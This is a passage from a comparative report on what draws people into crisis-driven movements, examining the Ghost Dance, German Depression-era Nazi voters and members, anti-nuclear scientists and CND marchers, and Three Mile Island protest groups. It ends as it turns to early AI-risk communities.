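Thornton first tested this on the 1890 dance, in 1981, and then on the 1870 one. In *Demographic Antecedents of Tribal Participation in the 1870 Ghost Dance Movement*, Thornton (1982) found 103 peoples who had known of the 1870 dance, of whom 82 had performed it at least once and 21 had not. He left out peoples who had never heard of it, since he could learn nothing from their absence. He had figures on recent population loss for only 64 of the 103.

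| Peoples who knew of the 1870 dance | Took part | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Lost half or more of their population since the 1850s | 33 | 8 |
| Lost less than half | 12 | 11 |
| 200 members or fewer | 50 | 4 |
| More than 200 members | 32 | 17 |

Thornton measured association with a coefficient called Q, which runs from −1 to +1 and is zero when two things are unrelated. For a two-by-two table, Q is the difference between the products of the two diagonals, divided by the sum of those products. For recent population loss that gives (33 × 11 − 12 × 8) / (33 × 11 + 12 × 8), or 0.58. In the 1890 study it was 0.63. Small size was even more strongly associated with dancing in both years, and in 1890, 31 of the 35 small tribes that knew of the dance joined.

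He also looked at losses since first contact with Europeans. Among the peoples who danced, 30 of the 53 with usable figures (57 percent) had lost at least four-fifths of their population since contact, as had 11 of the 19 peoples who refused (58 percent). Losses since contact therefore did not distinguish the two groups, although recent losses partly did. Anyone who had studied only the dancers would have mistaken the losses since contact for a powerful cause.

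These results are less solid than the coefficients suggest. When Thornton analysed small and large peoples separately, recent population loss still made a significant difference only among the small ones. Only four small peoples had escaped heavy losses, so that result depends on those four. He also changed the cut-off points between the studies. For recent population change, he separated shrinking tribes from growing ones in 1890, but for 1870 he separated tribes that had lost half their people from those that had lost less.

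Contrary to the crisis account, only one of the ten large tribes with heavy population losses since contact joined the dance in 1890. Thornton suggested that tribes that were still large after a long decline might have come to feel that they would survive. He proposed this after seeing the numbers, but a further test on the 1870 data supported it. Among the larger tribes, 23 of the 28 that first met Europeans in 1800 or later took part, compared with nine of the 20 that met them earlier.

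Dobyns (1986), in *We Shall Live Again*, a review of Thornton's book, objected that Thornton had counted different kinds of things as "tribes". Acoma, a single pueblo in New Mexico, counted as one, and so did Keres, the language spoken at Acoma and several other pueblos. Dobyns also thought the population figures were poor because they came from flawed work by Mooney. When Dobyns counted the pueblos separately, 20 more small groups entered the 1890 table as refusers. He says this strengthens Thornton's clearest correlation, presumably the one between recent loss and dancing. But his recount weakens the effect of size. In Thornton's book 32 of 37 small tribes danced, and in the recount 32 of 57 did, while the share of large tribes that danced stays at about 40 percent.

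Neither way of counting is obviously right, because neighbours influence one another. The refusals of twenty pueblos may reflect one decision that spread. Acceptances may also be linked, since Thornton's 1870 list includes at least six groups on one Oregon reservation, Grande Ronde, as separate participants.

Some of the reported refusals may also be false. The agent in charge of Wind River told Mooney in 1892 that the Ghost Dance had ended there. On his first night in an Arapaho camp, Mooney heard its songs coming from a nearby hill, and his interpreter said that he had never reported the dance and never would. The agent for Wovoka's people had denied that they danced. If officials elsewhere were as badly informed, some of the tribes that historians count as refusers may have been dancing.

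### Why the Navajo refused

Paiute messengers brought the prophecy to the Navajo of New Mexico and Arizona in the winter of 1889–90. The Navajo, who numbered more than 16,000 and were one of the largest peoples to hear it, laughed at the messengers. Washington Matthews, an army doctor who had studied the Navajo for years, thought they were too well off to need a redeemer. They owned about 1.6 million sheep and goats, roughly 100 for each person, and some 119,000 horses.

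The sociologist Bernard Barber turned this into a theory in 1941. He argued that the dance appealed to peoples whose way of life was breaking down, and that the Navajo were not yet deprived in that way. In a companion article, *A Socio-Cultural Interpretation of the Peyote Cult* (1941), he noted that in 1870 the Plains peoples still had their old way of life and did not take up the dance, but by 1890 their culture was crumbling and they did. He was wrong to say that the 1890 dance spread only on the Plains, since Mooney found it among the Pit River people of California and the Walapai of Arizona. But the comparison is a good one because it covers the same peoples before and after their losses.

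The anthropologist W. W. Hill disagreed in 1944. According to two summaries in Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1944*, his Navajo informants remembered the prophecy with anxiety. They feared the dead and anything connected with them, so the promise that the dead would return was a threat. They also doubted the story's source and suspected witchcraft. One of the summaries raises the possibility that the informants were telling Hill what he wished to hear.

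Testimony from the time partly supports both sides. Alexander Stephen, who lived near the Navajo and spoke their language, wrote to Mooney that a hopeful version was common among them in 1890, in which mythical heroes would return and drive out the Americans and Mexicans. But a family he camped with in 1891 had heard from a Paiute that a sorcerer who had once killed great numbers of Navajo was coming back with his victims. Hill's account explains why such a story might repel people, but the man who told it to Stephen called it "worthless talk", which sounds more like contempt than dread.

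Beliefs about the dead do not by themselves explain which tribes took up the dance. Hittman (1973), in *The 1870 Ghost Dance at the Walker River Reservation*, notes that the Northern Paiute also made a marked practice of avoiding the dead, yet both the 1870 and 1890 dances began with them. He traces the first dance to losses that included their land. The Hopi of Arizona commonly believed in a reunion with the dead in the underworld, but when four of them watched a Ghost Dance in 1891 and told their people about it, it made no impression.

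Thornton lists the Navajo as taking part in the 1870 dance, which, if correct, also supports Barber's explanation. The army had held thousands of Navajo captive at Bosque Redondo, in New Mexico, until 1868, so in 1870 they were poor and recently defeated. They presumably feared the dead as much then as they did twenty years later, but by 1890 their herds had grown. This evidence rests on a single entry, though, and Thornton counted a people as taking part if it had danced even once.

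## German voters in the Depression, when one crisis fed several parties

German voters in the early 1930s could choose among several rival movements that each promised a way out of the Depression, whereas the western tribes could only take up the Ghost Dance or refuse it. This report considers Nazi Party supporters alongside the Millerites and the Ghost Dancers only because scholars have studied them more closely than almost any other electorate. The comparison concerns how people come to support a movement, and it implies no likeness in aims or character between the Nazis and any other movement, past or present.

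By 1932 about 5.6 million Germans were registered as unemployed and industry produced less than half as much as in 1928, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Course of the Great Depression*. The table shows that source's index of industrial output beside the parties' shares of the vote for the Reichstag, the national parliament, from Virginia Tech's *Elections to the German Reichstag, 1928-1933*.

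| Election | Industrial output that year (1928 = 100) | Nazis | Communists | Social Democrats | Catholic Centre | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 100 | 3% | 11% | 30% | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| 1930 | 86 | 18% | 13% | 25% | 15% | 8% | 7% |
| July 1932 | 46 | 37% | 14% | 22% | 16% | 2% | 6% |
| November 1932 | 46 | 33% | 17% | 20% | 15% | 3% | 8% |
| March 1933 | 54 | 44% | 12% | 18% | 14% | 2% | 8% |

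In the Depression elections before March 1933, the Nazis and the Communists both grew, the liberals nearly vanished, and the Catholic Centre's share of the vote barely changed. Few historians count the March 1933 election as free, because Hitler was already chancellor and the police were persecuting his opponents.

### What district averages can hide

Germans voted in secret, and no reliable survey recorded how they voted. Researchers know how many people in a district voted Nazi and how many were unemployed, but not how many of the unemployed voted Nazi. Estimating individual behaviour from such totals is called *ecological inference*, and the mistake of assuming that individuals follow the pattern of the averages is the *ecological fallacy*.

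Neither the national trend nor the district results settle whether the unemployed voted for Hitler. Across Germany, the Nazi vote rose along with unemployment. But *Arbeitslosigkeit und Nationalsozialismus* (Falter, Link and colleagues, 2013) compared districts in the elections of 1932 and 1933 and found that the Nazis did worse where unemployment was higher. Even in districts with high unemployment, the unemployed could have voted Nazi in large numbers while their neighbours who still had jobs voted for the left.

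*Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) is the most careful attempt to get around the problem. It merges the returns from six elections, from December 1924 to March 1933, into 681 precincts whose boundaries had stayed roughly stable. It uses the censuses of 1925 and 1933 for each precinct's religious makeup and the sizes of five groups: the self-employed, blue-collar workers, white-collar workers, the unemployed, and domestic employees together with people who worked for their relatives.

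King and colleagues first use arithmetic to limit how many members of a group could have voted for a party. Suppose that 70 of the 100 voters in a precinct are self-employed and 60 of the 100 vote Nazi. At most 30 of those votes can have come from the other voters, so at least 30 of the self-employed must have voted Nazi. These limits are often too wide to be useful, so a statistical model then uses the differences among precincts to find the most plausible figure within them. King and colleagues ran the model separately for Protestant and Catholic areas with low, medium and high unemployment, so they did not have to assume that a shopkeeper in Catholic Bavaria voted like one in Protestant Pomerania.

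The model still has to estimate 30 unknown numbers from 11 known totals, which is impossible without assumptions, and the researchers say they cannot offer definitive answers. They also had to use unemployment in 1933 as a stand-in for unemployment in every earlier year. As a check, they estimated the difference between Protestants and Catholics, the only one nobody disputes, and found that 44 percent of Protestants and 16 percent of Catholics supported the Nazis.

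### Two kinds of hardship

In most democracies, a party that gains nationally gains by about the same amount in nearly every social group, and most German groups followed this pattern. Some historians had concluded that the Nazis were a "catchall" party of protest, but King and colleagues objected that this description fits almost any growing party. They therefore looked for groups that supported the Nazis much more or much less than the country as a whole did.

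The two groups that the slump hurt most, the unemployed and what King and colleagues call the working poor, shifted their votes in different directions. The working poor were self-employed people such as shopkeepers, artisans and small farmers, together with domestic employees and people who helped in a family business. They earned less than before, often much less, but were at little risk of losing their work.

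In July 1932, 31.1 percent of all eligible voters chose the Nazis. King and colleagues estimate that the figure was more than 60 points higher among the self-employed in Protestant precincts with high unemployment. That is hard to take literally, since it leaves only a few percent for every other choice. But in Protestant areas, all the working-poor groups supported the party more than the country as a whole did, whatever the local level of unemployment. Blue-collar and white-collar workers there who still had jobs stayed close to the national average. The unemployed were less likely than average to support the Nazis and turned mainly to the Communists, and in Protestant areas also to the Social Democrats.

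King and colleagues explain the split by voters' economic interests. The Communists offered policies aimed directly at the unemployed, but they also wanted to expropriate property, which could hardly appeal to a struggling shopkeeper. The Nazis promised to protect private property and revive business, and they attacked big firms. Germans scattered across several doctrines, as the crisis-reaction account predicts, but they seem to have sorted themselves by what they owned and what they had lost. People looking for relief from whatever doctrine offered it would have had no reason to sort themselves this way.

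Old loyalties could have produced much the same pattern. More than 97 percent of the unemployed had been blue-collar or white-collar workers, and many had presumably voted for the left before they lost their jobs. King and colleagues also estimated how voters moved between parties from 1930 to July 1932. No more than about 6 percent of Communist voters switched to the Nazis in any type of precinct. In Protestant precincts, the Nazis won about half of the people who had stayed at home or voted for minor parties, and between 15 and 34 percent of the conservatives' voters.

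The self-employed in Catholic precincts with high unemployment voted very strongly for the Social Democrats and the Centre. This result went against King and colleagues' theory, and they could not explain it.

### What party members stood to gain

Joining the Nazi party took more time and money than voting for it, since members paid dues and often campaigned. In January 1933 the party had about 850,000 members, a small fraction of its voters. William Brustein, an American sociologist, studied the members in *The Logic of Evil* (1996). He and the political scientist Jürgen Falter used the party's membership cards to sample about 42,000 people who had joined between 1925 and 1933. The cards record occupations, so Brustein could identify who had joined without inferring it from district averages.

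Brustein argued that people joined the Nazi Party because its economic programme served their interests. Before 1933 the Nazis wanted tariffs and import quotas. Coughlin (1995) reports in *Rational Fascists?* that Brustein found industries that stood to gain from protection, such as construction and food production, supplied more than their share of members, while export industries such as chemicals and textiles supplied less. According to an H-Net review (1998), skilled workers, married white-collar employees and the old middle class made up the core of the membership. Brustein thought earlier writers had paid too much attention to how Germans reacted to events and too little to what they hoped to gain.

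Brustein's critics accepted that interests mattered but doubted that they explained as much as he claimed. Richard Hamilton, who had written a book on Hitler's voters, told Coughlin that Brustein had left out religion. The historian Michael Kater pointed to private music teachers, who he believed were heavily pro-Nazi because they resented the anti-Romantic taste of the 1920s. Other scholars disputed which industries Brustein had counted as exporters. Even with better classification, the cards would show only a person's job, not the reason for joining. A bricklayer may have joined because he wanted tariffs or because his brother-in-law was a member.

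Brustein also argued that antisemitism and extreme nationalism cannot explain the party's rise, because other groups had long offered both without success. That is a good argument that they were not sufficient causes, but it does not show that the people who joined were indifferent to them.

The historian James Sheehan objected that self-interest could not explain why support rose and fell so sharply between 1928 and 1933. The H-Net reviewer replied that the Depression had changed people's interests, so that a skilled worker had more reason to want the jobs the Nazis promised in 1933 than in 1928. This is a fair reply, but it means that self-interest explains only which party people chose, while the crisis explains when their support changed.

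### Catholics and their bishops

Spenkuch and Tillmann (2018), in *Elite Influence?*, found that religion predicted the Nazi vote far better than any other demographic or socioeconomic variable. According to Spencer (2020), in *Article Note*, a summary of their work, religious composition alone accounts for about 58 percent of the county-level variation in the Nazi vote. Protestants outnumbered Catholics by about two to one in the population and by about eight to one among Nazi voters.

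Catholics also tended to live in different regions and farm differently, so religion might only have been a marker for something else. King and colleagues thought much of the gap reflected interests. For example, the Nazis wanted farms to pass undivided to a single heir, which did not suit the small farms of the Catholic south and west, and local welfare programmes there had close ties to the Church and the Centre Party.

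To isolate the effect of religion, Spenkuch and Tillmann used the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, which let each German prince decide the religion of his subjects. The resulting religious map was still recognisable in 1932, and the princes' reasons, such as conscience or an alliance with a powerful neighbour, presumably had little to do with politics four centuries later. In a 2014 working version of their paper, they compared areas according to those old choices and estimated that Catholics were about 28 percentage points less likely than Protestants to vote Nazi in November 1932. The method fails if the princes' choices affected the vote other than through religion, but that effect would have to exceed about 12.5 points to overturn the conclusion.

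Spenkuch and Tillmann attribute most of Catholics' relative resistance to the Nazi Party to the clergy. After the 1930 election the German bishops forbade Catholics to join the party or vote for it, and threatened to excommunicate those who did. Some priests still openly sympathised with the Nazis, and within ten miles of 138 such priests, the gap between Protestant and Catholic support for the party was 32 to 41 percent narrower. These priests may have felt free to speak up because their parishioners already agreed with them, but the timing also suggests that the clergy influenced voters. *Who voted (and didn’t) for Hitler, and why?* (2017), Spenkuch and Tillmann's short account of the research, reports that Catholics' relative resistance crumbled once the bishops had taken a position favourable to Hitler.

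The Church also condemned the Communists, yet Catholics were as likely as Protestants to vote for them. Spenkuch and Tillmann suggest that Catholics drawn to the Nazis could settle for the Centre Party, which was right of the middle, whereas those drawn to communism had no similar substitute. If so, the bishops' warnings worked only on voters who had another party they found acceptable.

### Choirs, chess clubs and party cells

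Hannah Arendt and other theorists of "mass society" thought that totalitarian movements recruited people whose social ties had dissolved. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, tested this on 229 German towns and cities and found nearly the opposite. They counted 22,127 clubs in surviving city directories from the 1920s, leaving out political and religious ones. Most were choirs, sports clubs, animal breeders' associations and the like. They matched the towns with Nazi Party membership cards from Brustein and Falter's sample.

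Between 1925 and January 1933, people joined the Nazi Party at a 27 percent higher rate in towns with more clubs per head than the median than in towns with fewer. The link held when Satyanath and colleagues allowed for religion, town size and the share of blue-collar workers, and it held for both chess and hiking clubs and veterans' associations. Local unemployment did not significantly predict joining.

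Towns with many clubs may have been more nationalist to begin with, but Satyanath and colleagues reply that the club tradition dated back well before the Nazis. Towns that took part in the democratic congresses of the failed 1848 revolution, which proclaimed universal rights, still had more clubs in the 1920s, and these towns are unlikely to have had a long-standing sympathy for ideas like Hitler's.

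These are town averages again, so they do not show that club members were the ones who joined the party. For that, Satyanath and colleagues rely on case studies. The historian Rudy Koshar found that in the university town of Marburg, new party members belonged to more clubs than people who did not join. One new member was Emil Wissner, a salesman who had been in gymnastics clubs since 1904. He joined the party in 1929 and recruited many of his fellow club members.

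Satyanath and colleagues found that only the Nazi Party benefited from the clubs, although the network account implies that clubs would help all movements equally. Workers, among whom the Communists were strongest, were less inclined to form clubs and often had separate ones. The link between clubs and Nazi Party growth was strong in unstable German states outside Prussia, but in states with stable governments, towns with many clubs gained no more party members than towns with few.

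### When the Nazis grew, and why it was the Nazis

The Depression explains the timing of the Nazis' growth better than anything else. The party had been agitating for nearly a decade when it won less than 3 percent of the vote in 1928. The pattern extended beyond Germany. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, a comparison of several countries, found that right-wing parties opposed to the political system gained when economies did badly for a long time, but not when there were only one or two bad years. The voting system also made a difference.

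As with the Millerites, however, other things changed at about the same time. In 1929 the publisher Alfred Hugenberg and the conservatives ran a media campaign against a treaty on war reparations, which by the spring of 1930 had made Hitler a household name. In March 1930 the party published a detailed farm programme, and its support among farm workers in Protestant areas rose sharply. Clubs mattered most between 1925 and 1928, before the slump, and the members who joined the party then helped to bring in later ones. The party therefore already had a local organisation when the crisis gave it a far larger audience. Votes also did not follow hardship closely from month to month. Between July and November 1932, with millions still out of work, the Nazis lost about four points and the Communists gained three.

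The Depression explains much less about why so many people turned to the Nazis in particular. It hit Protestants and Catholics, shopkeepers and factory workers, but these groups voted differently. American industry shrank about as much as Germany's, but American politics did not radicalise similarly. Someone who knew in 1928 only that a long depression was coming could have predicted that the established parties would lose votes overall. To predict which parties would gain those votes, and that the Catholic Centre Party would lose hardly any, they would also have needed to know which voters owned property and what the bishops would tell their parishioners.

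## Scientists and marchers against nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1983

The movements against nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for those about AI. In both cases people feared a catastrophe from a new technology, and some of the people building it warned the public. The first to warn about nuclear war were scientists who had built the bomb, and some staff of AI companies now give warnings about AI. Unlike Miller's listeners, the scientists already knew that the destruction was possible.

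### The laboratories organise

Organised dissent within the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, started at its Chicago laboratory. *Case study* (Smith, 1976) describes how researchers there turned their attention from military necessity to the ethics of using the bomb as Germany's defeat approached.

In June 1945 a Chicago committee under the physicist James Franck argued that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would set off an arms race. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the committee's report was mainly the work of Eugene Rabinowitch, who later became that magazine's founding editor. Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and 68 other project scientists also wrote to President Truman to argue against using the bomb, but the government used it.

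These dissenters were unusual. Garisto (2021) notes in *December 1945* that most of the atomic scientists at first supported the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Few had left the project when it became clear that Germany would not build the bomb they had feared, and at Los Alamos only the physicist Joseph Rotblat did.

After the bombings, scientists at the main laboratories formed associations, but for two months they said little in public because the War Department had asked them to keep quiet. They began to speak out after two members of Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill on 3 October 1945. The bill would have put atomic energy under a powerful commission and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. Many scientists expected military officers to run the commission. By the end of the month, delegates from every major laboratory had met in Washington and founded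 the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. They lobbied senators, Truman dropped his support for the bill, and in 1946 Congress put atomic energy under civilian control instead.

The campaigners were mostly young. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) reports that only six of the 23 delegates at the Washington office in November 1945 were 35 or older. Time's *The atom bomb ended the war and changed the world*, from early 1946, claimed that nine out of ten of the young lobbyists had never voted. But Garisto traces the movement partly to the 1930s, when unemployment had driven some scientists into left-wing politics and into the American Association of Scientific Workers, a body close to a trade union. A few people with political experience probably led many who had none.

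Garisto also stresses a more accidental cause. The army had connected scientists as never before by gathering them into a handful of laboratories. When the bill appeared, scientists in Chicago sent telegrams to Los Alamos, and those in Oak Ridge telephoned New York.

### Others who knew as much

The standard history of the movement is *A peril and a hope* (1965) by Alice Kimball Smith, who had lived at Los Alamos as the wife of a metallurgist and later helped to edit the Bulletin. It gives the scientists' three main arguments, which were that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, that no effective defence against it existed, and that an arms race would probably end in the destruction of civilisation.

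The first two arguments depended on technical knowledge. The scientists knew that the only real secret was that the bomb worked, so other countries could repeat what they had done. At Los Alamos, people from the wartime radar laboratory studied defence against the bomb and thought an adequate one unlikely. The third argument was a forecast about governments, and knowing physics helped much less with that.

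Knowledge alone did not make scientists campaign. The heads of the project, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton and James Conant, knew as much as anyone, but Drueding lists all five among those who took no part in the movement. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence even signed a telegram supporting the May-Johnson bill. Compton refused to sign it and criticised the bill's secrecy rules before Congress, but he too thought scientists should speak on politics only as citizens.

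These men already advised the government, so unlike the younger scientists, they could raise their worries with officials in private, and they had learned to trust those officials. Some of the leaders may also have had more to lose. *Time* suggested that Lawrence kept quiet because his laboratory at Berkeley was still closely connected with the army. Briggle, in the encyclopedia article *Federation of American Scientists*, adds that Lawrence discouraged scientists from joining organisations with non-scientific aims.

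A sense of responsibility does not separate the two groups either. Oppenheimer said in 1947 that "the physicists have known sin". In a 1982 interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Alice Kimball Smith’s Interview*, Smith recalled that he joined the Los Alamos association after resigning as director, but felt that a government adviser could not be active in it and counselled the young organisers in private. Some members felt no guilt about Hiroshima. The physicist Hans Bethe, for one, believed that the bomb had saved Japanese lives by ending the war.

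Scientists' wartime experience seems to have mattered more. At Chicago and Oak Ridge, security rules had kept them from discussing their work with colleagues in other sections. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had insisted that they could talk freely among themselves. Los Alamos was the slowest to turn against the bill, and in mid-October its association's chairman, Willy Higinbotham, told Chicago that its members still disagreed. Drueding concludes that those who had worked under the strictest secrecy were the most opposed to more of it. Loyalty to Oppenheimer, who backed the bill, would also have slowed opposition at Los Alamos, and there are too few laboratories to separate the two explanations.

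The scientists may have organised to protect their work as well as to save civilisation. The bill threatened their careers, since a physicist who could not publish could hardly have one. Briggle estimates that roughly 90 percent of the project's scientists supported the Federation's mission, so agreement with it can hardly explain who became active. He puts the whole movement at about 3,000 people, a minority of American scientists.

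The movement declined even as the danger it had predicted grew. United Nations talks on international control reached deadlock, and from 1947 scientists with a record of political activity had trouble getting the security clearances they needed for their jobs. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, as the scientists had predicted, but by 1950, according to Drueding, money and political troubles had more or less shut the campaign down.

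### The educated middle class goes marching

Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in February 1958 opponents founded the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), which wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. Its supporters became known for their Easter marches between London and Aldermaston, where the government designed its warheads. Most of them had no inside knowledge of the weapons and had not helped make them, so neither expertise nor guilt about their own work could explain why they joined.

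The sociologist Frank Parkin tried to explain support for the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) by looking at supporters' occupations. For *Middle Class Radicalism* (1968), he surveyed several hundred supporters from 42 CND branches in 1965 and 1966. Support came mainly from the "educated middle class" (quoted in M.B., 1968, *Book Review*), and only 44 respondents were manual workers. The middle-class majority clustered in teaching, welfare work such as social work and medicine, and creative jobs, and few worked in commerce.

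Parkin argued that people who already held humanitarian values and disliked business chose jobs such as teaching and social work because they could live by those values there, and that the same values led them to CND. He thought that working among like-minded colleagues had less influence on their politics. If he was right, members' occupations mainly reflect beliefs they already held. Similarly, as discussed earlier, the Adventists' faith may have turned labourers into farmers.

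Parkin's finding also counted against the idea that protest attracts people who are poorly integrated into society. He pointed out that the middle classes are generally better integrated than poorer people, with secure jobs and more control over their lives. CND's supporters rejected some of the country's official positions but did rather well out of its institutions.

Parkin's interpretation of their motives is more doubtful. He thought middle-class radicals practised *expressive* politics, gaining satisfaction from acting on their values, whereas workers practised *instrumental* politics and wanted concrete results. Sedgwick (1968), in *They're Talking About Me*, replied that Parkin's own data did not support the contrast. Majorities of both classes in the sample wanted all major industries nationalised and unemployment benefit substantially increased. In Sedgwick's reading, the two groups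 resembled each other far more than they resembled the rest of their own classes. Sedgwick was hardly neutral, as he had marched with CND and belonged to a socialist group that Parkin had accused of half-heartedness. Still, abolishing the bomb would be a concrete result, even if campaigners did not expect to gain financially from it.

Sedgwick also noticed that young campaigners' support for CND seemed to have come before any wider political outlook. Parkin's order of events may be wrong for them. Perhaps they first met the campaign through friends or a march and worked out the rest of their politics afterwards, much as Lofland and Stark's converts formed ties with members before they accepted the doctrine.

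The survey's date is another weakness. By 1965, Sedgwick writes, the movement was "hardly more than a rump". Parkin therefore studied people who had stayed, and those who marched in 1960 and then drifted away may have been more mixed. He also sampled only supporters. Britain had hundreds of thousands of teachers, and the great majority never joined CND, so being the sort of person who becomes a teacher can have raised the odds of joining only a little.

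Later surveys found similar supporters. For *The Protest Makers* (1980), Richard Taylor and Colin Pritchard questioned people who had been active between 1958 and 1965, and found that they too were mainly educated and middle-class. Paul Byrne surveyed members in the 1980s for *The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament* (1988), and again found that graduates and people working in education and welfare were heavily over-represented. Veterans who answer a questionnaire years later are likely to be the more committed ones, but Byrne surveyed current members, many of them new.

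### Why 1958 and 1980?

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) had two big waves of support, from 1958 to about 1963 and from 1980 to the mid-1980s. The profile of its supporters hardly changed, so it cannot explain why their numbers rose and fell. Britain had plenty of left-leaning teachers in 1970, for example, when CND was tiny.

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) drew crowds of roughly 100,000 to Trafalgar Square at the end of its Easter marches in the early 1960s. In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. CND shrank from 1963, which suggests that people did not join out of fear.

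There are several possible reasons. Some people may have concluded from the crisis that leaders would back down before starting a nuclear war. Others may have felt that marching made no difference, since the crisis had begun and ended within two weeks. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain also signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. It removed no warheads, but it looked like progress and greatly reduced the radioactive fallout that had alarmed parents.

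The Labour Party conference voted for unilateral disarmament in 1960 but reversed itself in 1961, and CND campaigners quarrelled over whether to break the law. Both happened before the Cuban missile crisis, so CND might have declined without either the crisis or the treaty.

The second wave followed a NATO decision in December 1979 to station new American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe from 1983 unless arms talks made them unnecessary. Some of the cruise missiles were to go to bases in England. CND's national membership rose from a few thousand in 1979 to around 100,000 by the mid-1980s. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and a British government booklet on how to survive a nuclear attack at home also frightened people at about that time, but the missiles gave the campaign named sites, a timetable, and a decision that governments could still reverse. Support fell again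 later in the decade, when the superpowers agreed to scrap the missiles.

General economic distress explains the two waves of protest poorly. The second wave, in the 1980s, coincided with a deep recession, but the first began in good years, shortly after Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told the British that most of them had "never had it so good".

The history of the movement only partly fits Landau-Taylor's claim in Palladium that people lose interest in a predicted apocalypse after 20 or 30 years. If the wait began in 1945, interest should have run out between 1965 and 1975. The slump of those years fits, but the revival of 1980 does not. He argues that the story was renewed in the 1980s when nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block the sun and cause worldwide famine, replaced the older fear of radiation. The dates don't support this explanation, because scientists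 brought nuclear winter to the public only in late 1983, when CND had been growing for more than three years and had already held some of its largest demonstrations.

Neither wave lasted close to 20 years. Each rose and fell within about a decade, and the scientists' movement had faded within five years. Landau-Taylor could fairly reply that he is writing about what the public believes, and that many people who never marched, or who stopped marching, still expected a nuclear war. That may be true, but then his pattern describes only public concern and is very little help in predicting when people will join a movement.

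### Three Mile Island and sudden grievances

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, partly melted down, and roughly 150,000 people temporarily left their homes. Nuclear power is a different issue from nuclear war, and few people living nearby feared for humanity. But the accident let the sociologist Edward Walsh study how protest groups formed after a shock, in places where he could find out what had existed before.

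In a 1981 article, Walsh introduced the term "suddenly imposed grievances" and argued that some movements grow out of them. Many of his colleagues at the time, by contrast, believed that grievances explained little about movements, because people always have plenty to complain about and what varies is the money, time and organisation available for protest. Neal (1983), in *Resource Mobilization in the Case of Emergent Citizen Groups in Disaster*, reports Walsh's conclusion that researchers should treat discontent as a variable rather than a constant.

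Local sources partly support him. There had been little organised opposition to the plant before the accident. Three Mile Island Alert, a group in Harrisburg, dates its founding to 1977, but when it held a rally at the state capitol after the accident, The Sentinel, a local newspaper, noted that the group was not used to holding rallies. The loudspeakers failed, and most of those who spoke were worried residents.

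By May the group's newsletter (in Three Mile Island Alert's *TMI Alert 1979*, 1979) listed contacts for community groups in Middletown, Mechanicsburg, Newberry Township and several other places, along with a coordinator for them. In Lancaster, according to Friends Journal, a resident started the Susquehanna Valley Alliance from an office in the basement of the Quaker meeting house. Two women later told Frontline that they had founded Concerned Mothers and Women after having coffee with members of another new group, People Against Nuclear Energy.

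This burst of activity is hard to explain without the accident, but it also relied on existing organizations and ideas. Newcomers joined a group that had existed for two years, and a church lent a room. Walsh himself thought that groups form more easily where "an organized protest ideology is already available" (quoted in *Emergence of Interest Groups*, 1985), and by 1979 the American movement against nuclear power had supplied one.

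*Social Movement Involvement in the Wake of a Nuclear Accident* (Walsh and Warland, 1983) examines why so many people who share a grievance leave it to others to act. About 95 percent of residents near Three Mile Island had an opinion on whether the nuclear plant should reopen, yet 87 percent of opponents and 98 percent of supporters belonged to no group on their side.

The economist Mancur Olson famously argued that people have good reason not to join a movement if they will benefit from its success either way. But only about a quarter of the non-joiners gave reasons of that kind. Slightly more had not known there was a group to join. Some people who seem indifferent because they did not join may therefore never have heard from an organiser.

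Those who joined were more liberal than the non-joiners, had taken more interest in politics, and were more likely to have opposed nuclear power before the accident. Walsh and Warland spoke to them afterwards, so their earlier opinions are reported from memory, and activists may well remember having had doubts all along even if they did not. Even allowing for that, the accident affected people in the same few towns very differently.

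How people joined the groups also differed by community. *Differential Paths to Political Activism* (Cable, Walsh and Warland, 1988) compared four of the organisations. In two communities, most recruits did not come through existing friendships, and strangers allied around a shared grievance. In two larger communities, many activists had protested before, and friends brought in friends. Two years later the groups still differed in their ideas and connections. The network account therefore fits two of the four groups well. In the other two, the accident itself seems to have played much of the role that friends usually play in bringing people in.

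A sudden local danger may also draw in people CND would not have attracted. Neal studied 17 citizens' groups that had formed around disasters and hazards in six regions of the United States, and found them at every social level. Women led 11 of the groups, many members thought of themselves as housewives, some groups in very poor areas relied on the unemployed, and no students belonged to any of them. Neal left out branches of national organisations, which probably removed some of the more experienced campaigners, but the members still differed strikingly from Parkin's teachers and social workers. Perhaps giving up weekends to an abstract, distant danger depends more on education or values than giving them up to protect one's own street.

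The Cuban crisis is a problem for Walsh's idea, because it was as sudden and well publicised as any event of the century, yet it left the movement smaller. One difference is that the Cuban crisis ended, whereas at Three Mile Island the company wanted to restart an undamaged reactor, and residents could fight that for years. The May-Johnson bill and the missile plan of 1979 were also decisions that opponents could still stop. A shock may bring people into a movement mainly when it leaves them something definite to oppose. This is a guess made after the fact from a handful of cases, but anyone could test it against the next shock.

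## Effective altruists and rationalists, the first communities organised around AI risk

The first people to organise around AI risk began more than twenty years before chatbots could write a decent essay. Few of them built AI for a living, and they were not reacting to an accident or a government decision. The physicists who campaigned in 1945, by contrast, had already seen their bomb work. By 2024, an international movement of mostly young graduates ranked AI among the world's most urgent problems, and its donors were paying people to work on it.

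### From mailing lists to paid careers

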